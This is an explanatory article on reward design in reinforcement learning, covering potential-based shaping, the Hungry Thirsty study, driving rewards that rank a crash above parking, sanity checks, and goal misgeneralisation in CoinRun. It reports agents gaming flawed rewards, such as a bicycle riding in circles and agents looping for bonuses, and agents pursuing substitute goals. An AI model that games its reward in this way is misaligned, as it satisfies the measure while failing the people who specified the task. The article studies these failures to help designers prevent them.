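Anyone who writes a reward has to decide early on whether to reward the agent only for success (a sparse reward) or also at many steps along the way (a dense reward). In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto favour sparse rewards and tell designers to reward "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote this advice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and show that practitioners rarely follow it. They point out that Sutton and Barto break it themselves when they add a bonus for exploration to one of their example agents.

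### When the rules settle what counts as success

The advice is easy to follow in Go, as the reward design researcher W. Bradley Knox explains in his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If the agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, its expected return is its probability of winning, so the designer can say in plain words what the training will maximise. The designer needs to know very little about Go, because the rules define a win and a short program can apply them.

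Computer-checked mathematical proofs work the same way. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so a designer can give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof without knowing how to find one. Translating the theorem into the checker's language still takes some domain expertise. If the translation is wrong, the agent can earn full reward by proving something other than the intended theorem.

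Few tasks come with rules for scoring them. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists what a driving reward would have to weigh: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. No rulebook specifies how many minutes a smoother ride is worth, and a passenger, a cyclist and a taxi company would give different answers.

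Even when success is easy to recognise, a sparse reward may teach the agent nothing. Suppose success requires one particular sequence of 10 moves, with four options at each move. An agent that starts with random moves will succeed about once in a million attempts ($4^{10}$ is 1,048,576). Until then every run has the same return, so the training algorithm has no basis for favouring one over another. This problem largely disappears in Go when a program plays against itself, because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

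Designers add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. This speeds up learning but also gives them many more chances to reward the wrong behavior.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed toward the goal.

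Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell explained the failure and found a remedy in a 1999 paper. Klassen's slides about that paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the bicycle's problem to a row of four positions with the goal just beyond the last one. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. To encourage the bicycle to move toward the goal, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step forward between positions. The table shows the rewards the bicycle then earns by going one step forward and one step back.

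| Reward | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| With a bonus of 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| With the same bonus, and 3 taken away for each step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the original reward, each round trip back and forth subtracts 2, so the highest total is 97, from going straight to the goal. With the bonus, going straight there earns 106, but each round trip on the way adds 1. A bicycle that shuttles back and forth for 200 moves before finishing earns 206, and it can keep raising its total by putting off the goal indefinitely, even though reaching the goal is still worth 100.

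The last row of the table shows the remedy, which is to subtract on each backward step the bonus the bicycle gained on the forward step. A round trip then once again lowers the total reward by 2. The bicycle still receives the bonus immediately after each forward step, which speeds up learning.

### A bonus that cancels around every loop

To apply this remedy to any environment, the designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher in more promising states. In the example above, the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the difference between the two potentials. When later rewards count for less, the formula needs a correction:

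$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose state A has potential 0, state B has potential 3, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. Without the correction, the agent gains 3 by entering B and loses 3 by returning to A. Because the loss comes one step later, it counts for only 2.85, and each loop yields a net gain of 0.15. The correction multiplies the potential of the state being entered by $\gamma$, so the agent gains only 0.95 × 3, or 2.85, on entering B. The later loss of 3 also counts for 2.85, so the net gain from the loop is zero.

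The same cancellation works along a path of any length. For three steps, through states $s_0$, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)=\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0).$$

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent took. Shaping therefore adds the same constant to the return of every run from a given start, which leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged, including which one is best.

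Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the 1999 theorem and its conditions. A bonus of this form preserves the set of optimal policies. If the designer assumes nothing about how the environment behaves or what it rewards, no other form of bonus for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve that set, apart from rescaling the reward. For tasks that end, a later condition requires the potential to be the same wherever a run can end, and designers usually set it to 0 there.

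Many bonuses that designers write do not have this form. One common alternative is a bonus given once for each milestone. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards that language models write, a milestone bonus cannot accumulate, though it can still change which runs the agent prefers. A bonus repeated at every step is more dangerous, because it can lead the agent to favour longer runs and delay finishing.

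### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem compares the policies that an agent could end up with. It does not promise that the agent will learn faster, or behave well while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the difference in two small grid worlds. The agent had to pass through a single gap in a line of lava, or in a wall, to reach a goal in the far corner. It could see only a small area around itself. Reaching the goal earned at most 1, a run lasted at most 324 steps, and each condition had 10 training runs. These are the results for the lava world with the larger of two fields of view:

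| Bonus | Success after training | Early training runs that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Potential based on straight-line distance to the goal | 61% | 53% |
| Potential based on the shortest open path | 93% | 29% |
| Naive bonus for getting closer, with nothing taken away for retreating | 0% | 8% |

The naive bonus ruined learning in all 20 runs across the two worlds. The agent circled until time ran out, rarely going far enough to die. It collected a bonus of about 11 in each run, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1.

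Both potentials carry the same guarantee, but only the one based on the length of the shortest open path helped. It leads the agent through the gap, whereas straight-line distance draws the agent toward the lava or the wall. To calculate the shortest open path, the designer needs a map of the obstacles, which the agent never sees. The path-based potential's advantage over no bonus was borderline in the table's setting (p = 0.0499) and clearer when the agent saw less.

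The deaths happen because any state that ends the run has potential 0, including the lava. Elsewhere both potentials are negative, rising from −1 at the start toward 0 at the goal. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns a bonus of about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the bonuses from dying and from arriving are equal, so a fully trained agent gains nothing by dying. An agent early in training, which reacts to single steps, dies more often. These deaths only waste time in a simulator, but they would break a real robot.

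A good potential can also fail for no known reason. In the world with the wall and the smaller field of view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without a bonus learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small reward this potential gives an agent for standing still, but when they reversed that reward, 2 of 10 runs still failed.

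A potential amounts to a hint about how promising each state is. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent without one that starts with the potential as its first estimate of future reward. The ideal hint is the return that a perfect agent would get from each state. In a grid where moves succeed only 80 percent of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell approximated this return by counting the squares left to the goal and dividing by 0.8. Some more elaborate methods require knowledge that few designers have. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024), for example, develops rewards with a teacher who knows the optimal policy and its value in every state.

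Potential-based shaping is a fairly safe way to use domain expertise. A domain expert can say which states are promising, and if the expert is wrong, the agent may learn slowly or not at all, but the reward still describes the right task. Knowing that this form of bonus exists and that the more obvious ones are unsafe requires expertise in reinforcement learning.

### Thirty trained people and a very small world

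Most practitioners design rewards by trial and error instead of theory. They write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts, and 92 percent had designed their most recent reward this way. To find out how well this works, the researchers then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write a reward for a task with fully known rules.

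The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls between. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The aim is to be hungry for as few steps as possible, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty and walks back.

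A reward in this study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The obvious sparse reward is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Participants had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. They received $40, plus another $10 if their agent was among the ten best. The food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, and the reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water were.

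Booth and colleagues then calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and compared it with the best behaviour under the sparse one. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners. The other 53 percent failed to encode the task, and more training could not have corrected the agents' behaviour because the optimal policy itself was wrong.

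Of the 30 participants, 97 percent shaped their rewards even though nothing required it. The recordings suggest why so many went wrong. In 83 percent of the sessions, the participant judged how good each of the four combinations was and gave better ones higher numbers. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards add up over a run or how often the agent would be in each state.

### Adding up one participant's reward

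Participant 25 reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worse to be only hungry, worse still to be only thirsty, and worst to be both. The table compares the resulting reward with the sparse reward and with a dense reward that Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto found in 2009 to work best in a version of the task without a time limit.

| State of the agent | Sparse reward | Participant 25 | Singh, Lewis and Barto |
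|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

As a description of how pleasant each state is, participant 25's column seems sensible. As a reward, it makes the best policy to stay at the water and drink until time runs out. A rough sum shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, and the agent makes one lucky round trip:

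- It walks to the food without becoming thirsty: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7.
- It eats until thirst strikes, which takes 10 steps on average: 10 × 1.0 = 10.
- It walks back hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1.0) = −9.

The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water is thirsty on about 1 step in 11, because it drinks as soon as it becomes thirsty. It earns (10 × 0.3 − 1.0) / 11, or about 0.18 per step, which is 5.1 over 28 steps. Staying therefore earns more than the trip, even when the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty. The chance of that is $0.9^9$, or 39 percent. In the remaining cases, the agent has to turn round and walk back without having eaten, at −1.0 per step.

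If the food is three steps away, the same calculation gives 7.9 for a lucky trip of 16 steps and 2.9 for staying. The intended loop probably earns more reward there, so a participant who happened to watch an easy layout would have seen nothing wrong.

The error is the 0.3 that participant 25 gives the agent at every step when it is free of thirst. Being free of thirst matters in this task only because it allows the agent to eat, but the agent can collect this reward forever. Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward also encourages drinking, since it raises the reward of a hungry agent from −0.05 to −0.01. But a hungry agent never receives a positive reward, so it can't accumulate reward by staying at the water. Their reward function also gives less for being neither hungry nor thirsty than for being only thirsty, which nobody would choose if they were ranking states by how good they are.

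People sometimes made the mistake even when they understood the principle. Participant 23 said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The participant's own reward function still gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

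The study used one toy task, and its participants were 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students, 7 advanced undergraduates and 1 postdoctoral researcher, some of whom qualified by having passed a course. They had an hour, much less time than a working engineer would have, but real tasks have more than four numbers to set and seldom come with an agreed measure of success. The 53 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often professionals fail. It does show, however, that taking a course in reinforcement learning, or even doing research in it, does not reliably teach people to add up a reward before using it.

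### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

A designer who adjusts a reward by trial and error until the agent does well may also end up with a reward that works only with that agent's learning algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits only the data it was trained on.

The researchers first looked for overfitting without human participants, by training agents on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranking the rewards by the results. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Overfitting doesn't fully explain the result for the discount factor, because changing it can also change which policy is optimal.

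Changing the algorithm had similar effects. With one reward, an agent was not hungry for about 232,000 of its million training steps using the DDQN algorithm, but for 107 steps using A2C. The plain sparse reward was the best of the 107 tested for two of the four algorithms, A2C and PPO.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. Participant 20 tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN, then submitted one that scored about 1,000. The submitted reward's values had a broadly similar pattern but were up to 150 times as large. Multiplying a whole reward by a constant doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can disrupt a learning algorithm, which may be what happened here.

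The 68 percent figure warrants more caution than the 53 percent figure. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as having overfitted if any earlier reward clearly beat the final one with any of three standard algorithms, but they did not test the algorithm and settings the participant had chosen. This criterion is easy to meet, and it would also include participants who simply chose poorly among the rewards they had tried.

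Overfitting matters most to people who compare algorithms. If they tuned the reward on one algorithm, the comparison is unfair to the others. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that can be adjusted to help the agent learn. Knox gives the same advice and suggests plotting the totals of both during training, so that the designer notices if the learning reward keeps rising while the task reward falls.

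### Driving rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Knox and colleagues found the same habits in published research as in the Hungry Thirsty exercise. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and studied 10 in depth, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. All 8 teams that described how they designed their reward had used trial and error.

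Someone who knows nothing about algorithms can still test a reward function by checking whether it ranks outcomes as people would. Almost anyone would prefer a car that stays parked to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox illustrates how a reward can rank them the other way. If each stretch of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, a car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while the parked car scores 0.

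Nine of the 10 rewards allowed this comparison, and 7 of them preferred the crash. One of the 7 came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It pays 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of added speed. As Knox and colleagues write it out, total collision damage costs 0.00002, as much as the car earns by advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a route of 1 kilometre, they estimate the totals as follows:

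- Crashing halfway: 500 for progress, 3 for speed, −0.00002 for the damage and −2 for leaving the lane, or about 501.
- Staying parked: 0.
- Arriving safely: 1,003.

The other two rewards put the outcomes in the right order, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability $p$ of a safe arrival at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

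$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Here each $G$ is the return of one kind of drive. One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A car that waits until time runs out gets −1, a safe crossing gets 0.8 and a crash halfway gets −10.1. Solving for $p$ gives 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which means about five safe crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so under this reward driving scores better than waiting as long as the car covers at least 110 metres per collision. Under the other reward, the threshold is about 1 kilometre.

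For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 travels per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest would still approve of a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, to which the comparison does not really apply.)

To set the limit at one collision per 1,000 kilometres, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 90,000 instead of 10. Few designers would choose such a large number by intuition. Even then, the penalty might not work as intended, because some training code clips every reward to a fixed range, which would shrink the penalty without anyone noticing.

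One argument for lenient penalties is that an agent that crashes often at first may correctly conclude from a large penalty that it should never move, and then it will not learn to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they regard it as a learning problem that designers should not solve by misstating the task. A designer can instead start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

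Knox and colleagues were also confident that 13 of the 19 rewards used shaping, which means they included advice about how to drive, for example by penalising lane changes or rewarding overtaking. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Of the 10 publications they studied closely, 8 used shaping, and none of the 8 separated the advice from the definition of the task or discussed whether the advice was safe.

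These were research prototypes, most of which drove only in simulators. The calculations assume particular routes and speeds, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training. Different assumptions would change the figures, but hardly enough to justify a reward that gives a crash 501 and a parked car 0. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly finds that researchers in autonomous driving still give too little attention to reward design.

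### Which kind of knowledge was missing

The participants in Hungry Thirsty fully understood the domain, because its rules fit in a paragraph. Their invalid rewards therefore came from a fairly specific gap in reinforcement learning expertise. They knew the formula for the return, but most of them thought about single states when they chose numbers. The same gap explains why the bicycle rode in circles, since nobody doubts that a cyclist should reach the destination. It also explains the driving rewards that ranked crashing above parking. The researchers who wrote those rewards certainly knew that a crash is worse, but they made a mistake in how the rewards added up over a whole drive.

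The driving rewards show other signs of missing domain expertise. Knox and colleagues judged, in an assessment they call highly subjective, that all 10 of the rewards they examined closely left out at least one thing that matters, such as passenger comfort. A professional driver would probably have named it. A driving instructor who didn't know what a return is could also have objected to a penalty for changing lanes.

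Setting the collision penalty takes knowledge of both traffic safety and reinforcement learning. The acceptable number of kilometres per collision comes from accident statistics, but converting it into a penalty requires the calculation with $p$. Neither a traffic safety expert nor a reinforcement learning researcher is likely to reach 90,000 alone. Choosing the discount factor is difficult for a similar reason. One of the driving papers used a discount factor of 0.9 with ten steps per second, so a reward or penalty 2.2 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value. An experienced driver knows that looking 2.2 seconds ahead is not enough on a fast road, but could not tell from the figure 0.9 that the horizon was so short.

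## Testing a reward before training and diagnosing the agent afterwards

Designers in the Hungry Thirsty study could have caught most of the failed rewards in ten minutes by writing down a few possible runs and adding up the rewards for each. They would have seen that the wrong run had the higher total. This check is quick and doesn't depend on a learning algorithm, so it makes sense to do it before training anything.

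### Ranking a few runs on paper

A designer can start by stating what the return measures. In his lecture, Knox gives the exercise of getting a robot on a grid to reach a goal in the shortest average time. If the robot gets −1 for every step until it arrives, the return is minus the number of steps, so the highest return means the shortest time. If it instead gets 1 for each step toward the goal and 0 for any other step, the return counts steps toward the goal, which leaves the same loophole as the bicycle's reward. Another candidate gives 0 for steps toward the goal and −1 for all others. It works on this grid, but only if the designer knows which steps lead to the goal, and it fails when somebody moves the goal.

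Knox also warns that although rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, adding the same number to the reward for every step can change it, unless all the possible runs from a given state have the same length. For example, adding 2 to the reward of −1 per step makes each step worth 1, so the robot does best by never reaching the goal.

Next, someone who knows the domain lists pairs of trajectories that anyone would rank the same way, and the designer calculates both returns for each pair. If the reward ranks even one pair wrongly, it has a flaw. Knox and colleagues add that a single wrong pair does not show how serious the flaw is, although it is a bad sign if people feel strongly about that pair. The list should include a trajectory in which the agent does nothing, because an agent can nearly always do that.

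The list should also contain gambles. Suppose a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. A car that arrives nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent maximizing this reward would drive rather than stay parked. It would make the same choice whenever it expected to crash in fewer than one drive in six. Knox and colleagues recommend this test for any task with a safe default. In a video game, the default might be to finish the level now, and the gamble would be to stay for more points and risk running out of time.

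These tests are two of the eight "sanity checks" that Knox and colleagues developed and then applied to the published driving rewards.

| Check | What the designer looks for | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of acting instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | A flaw |
| Order of preference | Two trajectories that the reward ranks against general agreement | A flaw |
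| Risk tolerance | Gambles that the reward accepts and people would refuse | A flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | A bad habit in trained agents that raises their return | A flaw |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about that the reward ignores | A warning |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A warning |
| Trial and error | Weights adjusted until an agent did well | A warning |
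| Incomplete description | No clear statement of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or what ends a run | A warning |

Redundancy in a reward is easy to overlook. For example, a driving reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice. Neither penalty can simply be deleted, because the collision term also covers injured people and the repair term also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, and dropping the last.

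They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and they accept changes to the task reward when watching an agent has changed the designer's idea of the task.

### A score for agreement

The checks can show that a reward is flawed, but not whether a revision has brought it closer to what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks the same ones by their returns, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for the agreement between two rankings:

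$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other. The person does not have to compare every pair.

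In one example, a head waiter ranks five invented evenings with the robot waiter. The first of three candidate rewards gives 1 point per plate and subtracts 5 for toppling the wine cabinet. The second raises that penalty to 20. The third keeps the penalty at 20 but gives points for each dish a guest ordered, regardless of how many plates it arrives on.

| Evening | Head waiter's rank | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
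|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dishes, served with care | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Six dishes, then a stop when the electricity fails | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Six dishes split over 18 small plates | 3 | 18 | 18 | 6 |
| Nothing served | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve dishes and a toppled wine cabinet | 5 | 7 | −8 | −8 |
| **Coefficient** | | **0.2** | **0.6** | **0.95** |

Five evenings make ten pairs. The first reward gets six right and four wrong, so its score is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. It ranks the split plates above both better evenings, and the toppled cabinet above both the power cut and the evening with no service. The higher penalty corrects the two errors about the cabinet. The third reward also no longer ranks the split plates too high, but it ties them with the power cut, so its score is 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95.

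Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair begin from the same distribution of starting states, at least for tasks that never end. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't affect it either. A designer can therefore test a shaped reward directly. But rescaling a reward can ruin learning, and the coefficient won't reveal that because it measures whether the reward describes the right task, not whether an agent can learn from it.

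### Trying the score on practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, using a small version of Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw video clips of 12 trajectories, ranked as a domain expert might rank them. They then chose between two rewards at a time, with and without the score.

| | Rewards only | With the score | With the score and a plot |
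|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices that picked the reward with better training results | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Reported workload (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

Without the score, 55 percent of the participants did no better than chance, though three chose correctly every time. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". People took about twice as long without the score, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison leaves out the time an expert needs to rank the trajectories.

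The researchers ranked the trajectories by the task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking an expert. They used the same measure to decide which reward trained better agents. Participants who saw the score could simply pick the reward with the higher one. So the experiment mostly shows that the score predicts training results in a very small world when the ranking behind it is correct.

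*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up that was closer to real design work. Eleven other practitioners were asked to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers played the expert and chose the better landing in each of 148 pairs of video clips. The participants saw 15 of these pairs, along with the return their current weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw the coefficient, which updated after each change.

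Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time in the group with the score and 20 percent of the time in the group without it (p = 0.042). The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, respectively. For five success rates that average 20 percent, a standard error that large is possible only if one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more reward that worked nearly every time would have raised that group's average to about 40 percent. Results in the group with the score were also split, though less sharply. Reported workload was 30 percent lower with the score.

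Participants still adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score, compared with 50 times without it. Both groups had the information needed to count the wrong pairs themselves, so the benefit seems to come from having the count done for them.

### Trajectories nobody thought to include

With one more change, a deduction of a tenth of a point for each surplus plate, the third reward for the waiter gets all ten pairs right and reaches a perfect coefficient of 1. But it still doesn't account for dirt on the furniture or injured guests, because none of the five evenings includes them. A head waiter who didn't think of dirt when the designer was writing the reward may not think of it when ranking evenings either.

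Muslimani and colleagues advise including different kinds of trajectories, which they generate by partly training agents on several different rewards. This is a good idea because it adds variety and because an agent with a faulty reward may do something no person would have thought to list. Human demonstrations, which they also suggest, are less likely to show such behavior. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 trajectories closely matched scores based on 1,200. That is reassuring about sample size, but Hungry Thirsty has only 16 squares and two needs. A larger sample from the same sources can also miss the same behavior.

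### Finding out which part failed

When a trained agent behaves badly, the reward is only one possible cause. Andrew Ng illustrates this with a helicopter in his Stanford teaching slides. An engineer builds a simulator, defines a cost as the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and desired positions, and trains a controller in the simulator to keep the cost low. The controller flies much worse than a human pilot, so the engineer has to decide whether to improve the simulator, the cost function or the learning algorithm.

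Comparing the total cost of the controller's flight with that of a human pilot flying the same manoeuvre helps locate the fault. If the controller has the lower cost but flies worse, the cost function is wrong, and better training would make matters worse. If the pilot has the lower cost, the cost function ranks these two flights correctly, and the engineer should look at the controller, then compare the conditions in which it was trained with those in which it failed. The same reasoning applies to any agent for which the designer has a good run to compare.

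| Agent's return, compared with that of a good run | How the agent behaves | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Skilfully, but people prefer the good run | The reward ranks bad behaviour too high |
| Lower, even in training conditions | Clumsily | The agent has not learned enough |
| Similar in training conditions, lower in new ones | Clumsily in the new ones | The agent's skills do not carry over |
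| Similar in training conditions, lower in new ones | Skilfully, but in pursuit of something else | The agent learned a different goal |

The boat in the lagoon belongs in the top row because it outscored human players. If no good run exists, Knox and colleagues suggest making one by editing the recorded trajectory. The designer changes only the undesirable part and recalculates the return. Under the waiter's first reward, splitting six dishes across 18 plates earns 18, while serving the same dishes whole earns 6, so the reward has a loophole.

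Practitioners who work by trial and error tend to change the reward whichever row applies. When the second row applies, this can replace a correct description of the task with an incorrect one that is easier to learn. More training, another algorithm or a potential-based bonus would preserve the correct description.

### The coin at the end of the level

The last row describes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. This reward is correct if the task is to get the coin.

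During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. The game generated a great variety of levels, and the agent learned to get through them. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way. It had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin in every training level. The reward specified the intended goal, but the training levels did not distinguish that goal from going right.

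Langosco and colleagues distinguish the CoinRun agent's failure from one caused by a badly written reward. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on.

A success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent that runs through a level will often bump into the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, found that a standard trained agent picked up 59.1 percent of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in plain view behind the agent.

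Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games:

- Cheese always lay in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When it appeared elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner.
- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time.
- An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

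In the last example, the agent had learned to value keys, which were a means to the reward. Keys were more frequent than opened chests and predicted success nearly as well. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or occur more often.

To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

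One test for goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of an agent's trajectory. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, averaged over the possible reward functions with prior weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The second is its probability if it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that pursues nothing in particular. The goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, the larger of the two. In a small grid, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of 0.07. These probabilities are too hard to calculate in large environments, so in practice a person has to watch the agent and judge whether it is pursuing a goal.

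Inspecting the agent's predictions may not show what it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic's predictions were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases, away from the place the critic rated highest. So the actor had learned to go right and the critic to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

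Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of this game's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. The maze agent, however, kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. In each case, though, the designers already knew which two things to separate, and a designer who has never considered that the coin might not be on the right has no reason to move it.

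In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its results. But when the request depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggest that the internal state does not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent can't notice that the coin has moved.

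### Whether agents come to want reward

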